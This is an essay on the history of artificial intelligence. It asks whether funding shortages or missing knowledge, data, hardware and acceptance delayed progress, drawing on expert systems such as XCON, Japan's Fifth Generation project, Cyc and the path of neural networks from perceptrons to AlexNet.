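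A small number of groups also produced a disproportionate share of the results. Of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference, six came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and researchers who had trained with Simon or with one of his students. Haigh accepts that any slowdown hit laboratories like theirs hardest. AI work needed large and expensive computers, and a thousand new members without access to one could not replace a group that had lost its own. The membership figures therefore show that the field did not shrink, but not whether it lost the resources that mattered most.

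If a lack of resources had held AI back, other fields with the same sponsors should have suffered too. Military agencies paid for most early computing research, and ARPA supported graphics and networking as well as AI. AI researchers did not meet the extravagant forecasts they made in those years. Researchers in graphics, databases and scientific computing also made extravagant forecasts, but Haigh notes that they eventually surpassed them. The comparison is rough, because ARPA may have treated the fields differently and graphics had buyers outside government, but it suggests that AI faced a problem that the other fields did not.

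### Search and knowledge

The early symbolic programs solved problems by search. Suppose that a program has ten possible moves at every step. It must then examine

10^d

sequences to look d steps ahead, so a computer that can examine a million sequences sees six steps. A computer 1,000 times faster sees nine. If computing power doubles every two years, those three extra steps take 20 years. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill wrote of programs that prove mathematical theorems that it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

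During the 1970s, theorists showed that cleverer programming was unlikely to remove the difficulty. Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. Anyone can check a finished timetable quickly, but there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to arrange 20 exams, and each extra exam triples the number. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called *NP*, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. The timetable problem is NP-complete. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and most theorists believe that no such method exists.

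Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher whom Haigh quotes, writes that once his colleagues applied this analysis, the key problems in planning, learning, game playing and reasoning all seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Some were worse. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement in ordinary mathematical logic has a proof. The breakthrough that the founders hoped for, one general method that solves every case quickly, was probably impossible at any level of funding.

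NP-completeness only partly explains the slow decade. The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and practical cases can often be solved, as they are when schools schedule exams. It also came too late to explain the failures in translation that ALPAC described in 1966. The theory gave researchers a reason to stop looking for a general method, but they could still write useful programs that worked most of the time.

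Such programs needed a way to ignore most of the possibilities. If a program has enough built-in knowledge of its subject to discard eight of the ten possible moves at each step, it can search 20 steps ahead by examining about a million sequences (2^20). Without that knowledge, it would need about 100 trillion times as much computing power to search as far. If computing power doubled every two years, that increase would take about 93 years.

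The translations that ALPAC reprinted show what happened without such knowledge. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow". In a list of seeds that included wheat and peas, the Air Force's system printed "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. It also turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" also mean "cage" and "fabric". A person avoids these mistakes, which are not errors of grammar, by knowing something about plants and laboratories. Nobody had worked out how to give a computer enough of that kind of knowledge.

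By the 1970s, AI researchers increasingly worked on *knowledge representation*, ways of storing facts about the world so that a program can use them. In lecture slides, Haigh describes the shift as partly a response to critics such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus, who thought the earlier focus on reasoning methods was naive. The shift resembles the serial stages in the theoretical models, because researchers had to try general reasoning on realistic problems before they could see what it lacked. The next stage, collecting the knowledge, had hardly begun.

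More money might have shortened that stage, but it could also have paid for the wrong kind of knowledge. Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, told ALPAC that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that it required basic knowledge nobody yet had and nobody could predict when they would get it. He and the committee expected that knowledge to come from the study of language. The statistical methods that eventually replaced hand-written rules relied instead on large collections of machine-readable text. A better-funded programme after 1966 might have started collecting such text earlier, but the plan Pierce put to the NSF was mainly for computer tools that linguists could use to test their theories.

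## Historical records of the 1980s boom and the slump that followed

AI funding became plentiful in the 1980s. Most researchers now agreed that programs needed knowledge more than cleverer reasoning, and governments and companies paid for several large attempts to supply that knowledge. If money had been the main obstacle in the 1970s, these attempts should have produced breakthroughs.

### How an expert system works

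Each expert system applied its rules to one narrow task. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Herbert Simon, led this work with programs such as Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that "knowledge engineers" built these systems by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules. They then tested the rules on cases, and when the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

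The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical VAX computer had about 90 components, which the customer chose from several hundred. Some orders combined incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON added whatever was missing and drew diagrams showing technicians where to put everything. DEC's many earlier attempts to automate this job had failed.

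McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes how the program R1, also called XCON, works. Each rule consists of conditions and actions. One rule, slightly simplified, is: if the current task is assigning devices to controllers, a dual-port disk drive has no controller yet, and two suitable controllers are free, then assign the drive to both. The program keeps a description of the half-finished computer in its memory. It looks for rules whose conditions fit that description and carries out one of them, which changes the description. It repeats this until the configuration is complete.

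A typical run took about 800 steps, and on average three different rules could follow any given rule, so a blind search would have faced about 3^800 possible sequences. XCON avoided nearly all of that search because, in every subtask but one, the facts available at each step were enough to choose a correct next step. This was possible partly because the knowledge XCON needed was better organized than that of most professions. DEC's own engineers had designed the VAX, and two manuals listed many of the constraints.

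In late 1979 six experts spent one to two hours checking each of 50 configurations. They found 12 errors in XCON's knowledge, and after McDermott corrected the rules, it configured all 50 orders correctly. XCON then had 772 rules, 480 about configuration and the rest general. DEC later claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, gives a figure of $25 million for XCON.

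The difficulty was keeping the rules up to date. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account from DEC, suggests that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON had 2,500 rules when he wrote. By 1987 it had 6,200, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 a week. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

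DEC could afford the 59 staff XCON needed. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, far less than even the lower estimate of the savings. But a company that stood to save a tenth as much would have lost money unless it could manage with a much smaller team. XCON was a breakthrough on a narrow problem, and a small project produced it in less than a year. But nobody had a way for a program to acquire and revise its own knowledge, so each new application needed its own staff.

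### Expert systems and relational databases

XCON's success helped start a wave of investment. One entrepreneur recalled that a new expert system company seemed to appear every week. MIT alone produced two companies that made expensive workstations for running Lisp, the main AI programming language. The industry collapsed around the end of the decade.

Haigh compares this with the history of relational databases, which store information in linked tables. They also began as a bold idea, and people disputed whether it was practical. IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley, did the crucial work, and startups with close ties to universities sold the products. The inventors of both technologies won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Yet the database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

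The two industries had similar origins, so a lack of money or commercial skill is unlikely to explain why only one lasted. Haigh's explanation is that most companies couldn't build the in-house skills that expert systems required, especially after a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Companies that bought a database usually already had records to put in it, but those that bought expert system software still had to get the knowledge from their experts, and to keep doing so. This is a single comparison, and Haigh made it knowing how both industries had turned out, but it fits DEC's experience.

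### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after three years of planning and well over a hundred meetings. The planners wanted a new kind of computer for *logic programming*, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the target as a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

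The project lasted 11 years and cost about 54 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to $417 million. The central institute, ICOT, had 90 members at its height, and another 500 people worked on the project at companies. They built five models of parallel computer. The largest had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. They also wrote a programming language, an operating system and a theorem prover that later settled some open problems in algebra.

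Opinions of the result depend on what people think the project was for. Tech Monitor reported at the time that it had failed to produce computers that reason as people do, and that most of the companies involved had built only one-off prototypes. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. MITI's own review committee rated the work highly as research. But Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, records that the committee also found the results too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years.

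Ehud Shapiro, who had designed one of the logic programming languages that influenced the project, was sympathetic to it. Shapiro (1992) describes the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" in which speaker after speaker from the "Logic Programming Mafia" urged two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. He thought the project had reached its technological goals. But he and others had hoped that ten years of work would prove logic programming superior beyond doubt, and the applications had shown only that it was practical. He thought this was partly because too little time was left for applications, but more because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, away from the people who needed them.

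The hardware made matters worse, because ICOT's major programs ran only on its own machines, and by 1992 manufacturers were starting to sell general-purpose parallel computers. MITI then spent another 1.3 billion yen a year for two years, largely on rewriting the software for ordinary machines. According to a June 1992 New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the path had seemed wise in 1982 but no longer matched the direction of the computer industry. In Hooker's terms, the project lost the hardware lottery even though it had designed its own hardware. Long-term funding kept it on a path that a project with less money might have had to abandon sooner.

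In 1982 Shapiro wrote that the project's success would come from its leaders' vision and enthusiasm and a promising path of research, not from "the amount of money invested in it" or the number of people working on it. Ten years later he repeated the statement and said he still believed it.

### Strategic Computing and Cyc

Feigenbaum presented the Japanese project to Americans as a major economic threat, and fear of Japan led to more public funding. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative. It told Congress that the programme would lead directly to military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. According to Haigh, the programme was based on the assumption that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. DARPA therefore paid for new microelectronics and parallel supercomputers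 as well as AI software. This money was in addition to its funding for basic AI research, which stayed at about the same level.

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle, its flagship project. Budget cuts contributed to the retreat, so the Strategic Computing programme was not a clean test of the assumption behind it. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, write that DARPA's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance numerical computing.

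If computing power doubled every two years, machines were about 1,000 times as powerful in 2003 as in 1983. Hand-written rules still couldn't cope with ordinary language, so hardware was not the main thing those methods lacked. Speech recognition was an exception. It progressed well under Strategic Computing, and its later success did depend on more computing power, combined with a method that relied much less on hand-written knowledge. Some of the vehicle work also proved useful, because a DARPA-funded group at Carnegie Mellon laid an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

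With Cyc, Douglas Lenat tried to fix the shortage of knowledge directly. He wanted to give a program so much everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that entering the first part by hand would take about 2,000 person-years. His sponsor was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan.

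Haigh writes that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. These figures seem too high for Cyc alone and may describe MCC as a whole, in which case Cyc was a much smaller investment. Four hundred people would have completed 2,000 person-years of work in five years, by about 1988, but Cyc stayed at MCC until 1994 without reaching its goal. The sum would also exceed the whole budget of the Fifth Generation project.

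The difference affects what we can conclude from Cyc about money. If the project had 400 researchers, it would have had more than twice the effort that Lenat thought necessary, and its failure would be strong evidence that it did not lack effort. It might just have been slow if the team was much smaller. But a private company took the project over and kept adding rules for decades without getting the result Lenat wanted. Haigh suggests that the project struggled partly because nobody could build a single consistent body of everyday knowledge. Having more people enter facts would not have solved that problem and might have added to the contradictions.

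### A forecast of winter

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), includes his description of a worst case five years ahead, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". He did not think this or even a milder version was very likely.

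| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987 and changed direction |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and the Japanese government gets out at once | Companies had little use for the results, but the government kept paying until 1995, including the follow-on project |
| Every startup fails | The expert system industry collapsed, and investors lost interest in new AI companies |
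| Large companies lose interest | AI groups could no longer count on support, though some survived under other names |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but Haigh found no sign that established AI professors left in large numbers |
| Everybody renames their research | Much work continued under labels such as "business logic" and "machine learning" |

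He was mostly right about the United States and wrong about Japan. MITI spent about 7 billion yen a year on the project from 1989 to 1991, up from less than 3 billion a year at the start. Japanese spending was therefore near its peak in 1989, the year of the imagined collapse. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, expected American government funding to continue because officials were taking an orderly approach, but DARPA dropped its vehicle little more than three years later.

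Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, told the panel that someone from DARPA had said the agency had more money for scientific research than researchers to spend it on. He said companies were hiring people who had read one book on AI, and students were starting to think that a doctorate meant building another expert system. Ten years earlier, he had expected to solve his own research problems in ten years. He now thought fifty might not be enough, and said fewer people were working on the hard problems and more on applications.

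Schank wanted more people to do science, so he had a reason to make the shortage sound serious, though he ran a company himself and was not against commerce. Polit's account of DEC supports his claim that researchers were scarce, since several groups inside the company were competing for a few trained AI researchers. DEC eventually set up its own training, which took a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship just to produce maintenance staff. A budget can double in a year, but the supply of experienced researchers takes much longer to grow, so in the short run much of the extra money probably went into higher wages and moved existing researchers from open problems to products.

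### What grew during the slump

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. But AI gained a larger place in teaching while conference attendance was falling. In 1991 the two main American computing societies included AI and robotics among ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover, though only for nine lecture hours.

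The methods also changed. Early AI programs mostly treated statements as true or false, and the expert systems that did express doubt calculated it from arbitrary rules. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced these with probability theory. He started from Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

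Suppose that one computer in 100 has a faulty disk, that a faulty disk triggers a warning 90 percent of the time, and that a sound disk does so 5 percent of the time. After a warning, the probability of a fault is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15 percent. Most warnings come from sound disks because sound disks are so much more common.

Many uncertain facts are hard to handle together because they can combine in so many ways. Describing 20 yes-or-no facts fully takes a probability for each of about a million combinations. A *Bayesian network* draws an arrow to each fact from those that directly influence it, and treats the other links as indirect. If no fact has more than three direct influences, each needs at most eight numbers, so 160 are enough for all 20. When new evidence arrives, the network updates the connected probabilities. Pearl developed the idea from the mid-1980s and published a book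 on it in 1988. According to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, leading researchers from both the symbolic and the neural network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. Students around the world learned the approach from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig in 1995.

Speech recognition at IBM used probability in a different way. Jelinek's group wanted the sequence of words W that was most likely given a recorded sound, which is the sequence with the highest value of

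P(sound | W) · P(W)

The second factor measures how plausible the words are as English. It comes from the group's word-to-word probabilities, which in the simplest version are ratios of counts:

P(next word | previous word) = (count of the pair) / (count of the previous word)

Linguists don't have to write rules for a system that counts word pairs, but the counts require an enormous amount of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 25 million possible pairs. One million words of text would supply an average of one observation for every 25 pairs, while the 100 million words from the antitrust case would supply an average of four per pair.

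The luck of the lawsuit probably brought the breakthrough forward by years rather than decades. Mitch Marcus of the University of Pennsylvania later led an effort to assemble a large collection of text for the same purpose, and the Web would eventually have supplied far more. By then computers were also cheaper. In 1984, IBM's mainframe needed a night for each sentence. If that night was ten hours long and a sentence takes ten seconds to say, the machine was 3,600 times too slow. Closing that gap takes almost 12 doublings of computing power, or about 18 years if power doubles every 18 months. Usable dictation programs arrived after about 15 years, by the end of the 1990s, and they ran on home computers that cost far less than a mainframe, so better methods must have helped.

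### Did the slump help?

Haigh argues that when people lost faith in the dominant approaches, they left room for new ones. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s. By the early 2010s, researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, had built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning with an internal model. Other researchers bred programs by repeatedly recombining the most successful ones, or studied self-copying programs as a form of artificial life. Artificial life soon faded as a field, but some new approaches should fail if nobody can tell in advance which one is right.

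The slump probably didn't produce the most important ideas, because work on them began before it. Jelinek's group started in the 1970s, and Pearl was working on his networks at the height of the boom. Bell Labs was already training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s. IBM and Bell Labs funded their own projects for business reasons, and IBM didn't even regard its speech project as AI, so a collapse in AI's reputation could do little to help or harm them. Cheaper computers would have favoured methods that learn from data whatever happened to expert systems.

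The slump may still have affected how quickly other people took up these ideas. Students had less reason to specialise in writing rules once they could no longer expect a well-paid job doing it, and professors whose old methods had lost prestige risked less by trying probability. But scarce grants meant fewer places for graduate students and young researchers, the people most likely to work on something new. Haigh's evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

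Countries without a slump offer a possible comparison. Japan kept its large project on logic programming until 1993. ICOT used a statistical method related to Jelinek's to predict protein structure, but Uchida reports interesting results from it only in the smaller follow-on project. That fits the view that generous funding can prolong an old approach, though this was only one project, and its plan was unusually fixed. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If Korean researchers turned to statistical methods as early as Americans did, the slump was probably unnecessary for the change, whereas a later turn would strengthen Haigh's argument.

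## The case history of neural networks: what was missing, and when it arrived

Expert systems stalled in the 1980s despite ample funding. Neural networks, which most AI departments ignored at the time, eventually succeeded, so their history is a good place to look for causes of delay other than funding. Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptron in the late 1950s, but the result that convinced most researchers didn't come until 2012. Neural networks first needed several things that were missing, and these arrived decades apart.

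### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The US military funded Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron as an experiment in image recognition. Motors turned the dials that stored its weights. In a simple perceptron with inputs x and weights w, an output unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold θ:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ, and otherwise y = 0

To train it, an operator who knows the correct output d shows it an example, and each weight then changes by a small amount:

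change in w = ε · (d − y) · x

If the output is right, d − y is zero and nothing changes. If the output should have been on, the rule raises the weights from all the active inputs and lowers the threshold. If it should have been off, the rule does the reverse. If some set of weights can do the task, this rule eventually finds one.

Some very simple tasks have no such set. The standard example is *exclusive-or*, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

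| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ is therefore greater than θ. The fourth condition requires the opposite, so no choice of weights and threshold meets all four conditions, and neither more training nor a faster machine can help.

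Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind for larger pictures in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A network with a hidden layer can compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on if both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. But the perceptron rule can't find the hidden units' weights, because it needs a correct answer for every unit, and the examples give one only for the final output.

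Many accounts say that researchers abandoned the field at this point until the 1980s. Schmidhuber (2022) objects in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that other people had already solved the problem. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a way to train networks with any number of layers. They added one layer at a time, fitted it to the examples by regression, and used separate data to remove units that didn't help. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. In Japan, Shun-Ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all the layers together by small corrections. He and a student did this with a five-layer network in which two layers could learn.

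Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his history features his own team prominently. That matters less here, because he was not involved in the 1960s work. If he is right, a solution already existed in other countries, but Minsky and Papert's readers didn't know about it, so conceptual readiness was incomplete.

### Back-propagation

Back-propagation, the method that eventually spread, gives each hidden unit an error signal, which the perceptron rule does not. The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit h = w₁x and one output y = w₂h. Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the correct output is d = 2.

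1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit gives 0.5 and the output is 1, so the error E = ½(y − d)² is 0.5.
2. Find how the error changes with the output. The slope is y − d = −1, so a higher output would reduce the error.
3. Find the slope for the last weight. It is (y − d) · h = −0.5.
4. Pass the slope back to the hidden unit. It is (y − d) · w₂ = −2.
5. Find the slope for the first weight. It is −2 · x = −2.
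6. Move each weight against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ becomes 2.05 and w₁ becomes 0.7.

The new output is 1.435, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.16. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the slopes that come back along all its outgoing connections. The whole backward pass takes only a few times as much calculation as the forward pass. Finding the slopes by changing one weight slightly at a time and rerunning the network would take 60,000 runs per example for a network of 60,000 weights.

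Steps 3 to 5 use the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz published in 1676. Schmidhuber argues that back-propagation is more than the chain rule, because there are many inefficient ways to apply that rule to a large network. He credits Henry Kelley with a 1960 precursor in control theory, Seppo Linnainmaa with the general method in 1970, and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982, extending his 1974 thesis. Hooker dates the earliest version to 1963 and Linnainmaa's to 1976. Schmidhuber complains that some people who republished the method in the 1980s did not cite this earlier work.

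Few people now claim that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were the first to discover backpropagation. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* says that others had already discovered the basic idea, and credits their 1986 paper with making it popular. People still disagree about how much credit they deserve for popularising it. The gap of at least 16 years between the method's publication and its wide use matters more for the question of timing.

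In the conference talk *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) attributes part of this delay to hardware. Until the 1980s, researchers built networks from units that were either on or off, because multiplication was slow. If every input is 0 or 1, the machine only has to add up weights. But an on-off unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at its threshold, so back-propagation has no error signal to pass back. It needs units with graded outputs, which LeCun says became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions per second. Researchers therefore needed fast arithmetic to use back-propagation, and perhaps also to think of it.

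Hardware only partly explains the delay. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. At that rate, a demonstration that took an hour in 1985 would have taken about six weeks on equally expensive equipment in 1970, which was slow but feasible for a determined laboratory. Linnainmaa's method and Amari's experiments were available by then, but there seems to have been nobody who knew about them, had a computer to spare and thought the result would matter.

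### Reading checks

Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and applied back-propagation to handwritten digits. He used a *convolutional network*, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Each filter is a small grid of weights, typically 5 by 5, that slides across the image and responds wherever a particular shape appears, such as a diagonal stroke. Another layer then summarises neighbouring responses at a lower resolution, so it matters less if the digit is slightly off-centre.

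Sharing weights in this way makes a network much easier to train. Connecting all 400 pixels of a 20-by-20 picture to 400 hidden units takes 160,000 weights, while one 5-by-5 filter covers the same picture with 25. Kunihiko Fukushima had already published the basic design in Japan in 1979, and Alex Waibel had combined convolution with back-propagation for speech in 1987.

The US Postal Service supplied the training data because it wanted machines to read ZIP codes. NCR began building the technology into its commercial check readers in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. LeCun estimates that by the late 1990s his team's system was reading 10 to 20 percent of all checks in the United States.

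Despite commercial success on that scale, interest in neural networks had already fallen by the mid-1990s, and LeCun describes a second "neural network winter" that lasted more than a decade. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method that separates two categories by the widest possible margin. LeCun and others got poor results when they tried neural networks on larger and more complex images.

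LeCun gives several reasons for this winter. Before the Web, large sets of labelled examples existed only for a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. Training a simple network to read characters could take weeks on a workstation that did ten million operations per second. Two weeks at that speed is about 12 trillion operations. A graphics chip of the early 2010s, at about a trillion operations per second, could in principle do them in 12 seconds. A researcher who needs two weeks to test each idea can test only 26 in a year, and so learns far less than one who can test an idea in a few hours.

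Researchers also had to write their own software. LeCun and Léon Bottou started building a neural network simulator in 1987, but it didn't become open source until 2002, when they were leaving AT&T. Hooker adds that Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI students learned, suited logical rules but were cumbersome for neural networks. Anyone outside Bell Labs who wanted to repeat LeCun's work therefore needed his programming skill as well as his idea.

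### Labelled images and graphics chips

Fei-Fei Li began to build ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 without neural networks in mind. Her earlier collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images, and she had noticed that recognition programs did better with more, and more varied, examples. She based her target on a vision scientist's estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She took the names of about 22,000 kinds of thing from WordNet, a database of English words, and planned to find pictures of each with Google's image search and have students check them.

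Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that checking the images for ImageNet would take more than 18 years. Li then heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people anywhere do small tasks for pay, which had opened a couple of years earlier. Using it cut the time to two years, and she could afford to have three people look at each of the 14 million images. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". When she presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave her a poster instead of a talk.

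The other ingredient was the *graphics processing unit* (GPU), a chip made for video games. It has hundreds of small processors that draw different parts of the screen at the same time. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions that don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do many of them at once. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use its GPUs for other calculations. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70 percent by the end of 2008.

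Li turned ImageNet into an annual contest, with 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with hardly any improvement in the second year. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which they had trained on two GPUs. By LeCun's figures, it cut the error rate from 25 percent to 16 percent. The team published its code, and within two years almost everybody in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

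According to Understanding AI, AlexNet differed from LeCun's networks of the 1990s mainly in size. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet also used better methods. Its hidden units passed on positive signals unchanged and blocked negative ones, which made deep networks easier to train. During training, a technique called dropout switched off units at random so that the network couldn't rely too heavily on any one of them. A modern re-run of LeCun's 1989 network, described later, gives a better idea of how much such changes contribute.

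### Testing the hardware lottery

Hooker treats this history as her main example of a hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines. An ordinary processor fetches data through a single narrow channel, so it spends much of its time waiting for data when it trains a deep network. In her view, neural networks were a good idea for decades but lost because standard processors were bad at the operation they needed most. They succeeded after sales to video game players had funded the development of graphics processors, which were better at it.

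According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. If they were 200 times faster and computing power doubled every 18 months, ordinary processors would have taken roughly 11 or 12 years to catch up, and AlexNet could have been trained on a cheap desktop computer without GPUs in about 2024. A large company could have paid for enough ordinary processors to train a similar network sooner. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, a task other researchers did a year later with two cores and four GPUs. Two students and their professor probably could not have trained AlexNet in 2012 without GPUs, so the hardware affected who made the breakthrough at least as much as when it came.

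Bell Labs had already tried something close to a test of Hooker's argument. In the early 1990s it built a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations. This advantage was at least as large as the one GPUs had in 2012, but no revolution followed. ANNA came close to commercial use, but the company chose software on standard signal processors instead. Two years after ANNA, general programmable chips could run the same networks just as fast.

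ANNA is an imperfect test, because it was designed to run networks, not train them, and there was no ImageNet to train them on. LeCun concludes that specialised hardware doesn't enable new methods and that GPUs succeeded because they were cheap, common and easy to program. If he is right, an idea needs both a fast chip and the luck that a large market pays for that chip for some other reason.

The larger weakness of the hardware lottery argument is that the known cases can't show how often good ideas fail for lack of hardware. Neural networks are a famous example because the hardware eventually came. If another idea from 1975 needed a machine that nobody ever built, it is now forgotten, and nobody can say whether it was good. Suitable hardware also isn't enough to save an idea, since Lisp workstations and the Fifth Generation computers didn't save symbolic AI.

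Social exclusion, such as the omission of neural networks from textbooks, is a rival explanation to hardware. Comparing fields that had the same machines is one way to separate the two causes. After 2006, researchers in speech, vision and language had equal access to GPUs, so if hardware alone decided the date, all three fields should have changed at the same time.

By 2009, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM were using deep networks to cut their error rates in speech recognition, and within 18 months these systems were running on Android phones. Hinton and two of his students had taken only months to match a system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. Deep networks changed computer vision in 2012 and language processing last, although Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston had already set records on several language tasks with a kind of convolutional network.

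Speech recognition probably adopted neural networks early because it had large labelled datasets long before computer vision did. LeCun blames researchers' judgement for the later change in vision and language. He writes that vision researchers "largely ignored" record-breaking results by convolutional networks before 2012, and that language researchers were sceptical too. He is describing the reception of his own work, so he may underrate honest doubts about it. But Li, who had no stake in neural networks, similarly recalls that most people in her field saw them as a "dusty artifact" in a glass case.

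I estimate that exclusion delayed computer vision by a few years at the end, and that missing data and compute account for most of the 15 years before that. The delay from 1970 to 1986 is harder to divide between these causes, because nobody tried back-propagation on a network when it was expensive but possible, and both the expense and what the textbooks said were reasons not to try.

### How much depended on a few people

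Hinton worked at four research institutions between 1976 and 1986 because few departments wanted somebody who studied neural networks. Around 2003 he, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio began a series of workshops and summer schools to revive interest in the subject, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. By 2007 other researchers had become interested in a method that first trained each layer on unlabelled data. Many came to believe that deep networks could not learn without it, and this theory helped the revival succeed, although it turned out to be wrong. In 2010 Dan Ciresan, in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, showed that plain back-propagation was enough for important tasks if the network ran on a GPU.

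Ciresan's group is also the best evidence that the breakthrough did not depend on the Toronto group. Its GPU-trained convolutional network, DanNet, won a Chinese handwriting contest in May 2011, the traffic sign contest that August, and two more contests in 2012 before AlexNet's victory. These dates come from Schmidhuber, who has an obvious interest in them. But LeCun, whom Schmidhuber has often criticised, also writes that researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and Schmidhuber's institute had run convolutional networks on GPUs before Krizhevsky did. If Krizhevsky had chosen another project, somebody else would probably have won ImageNet with a similar network within a year or two.

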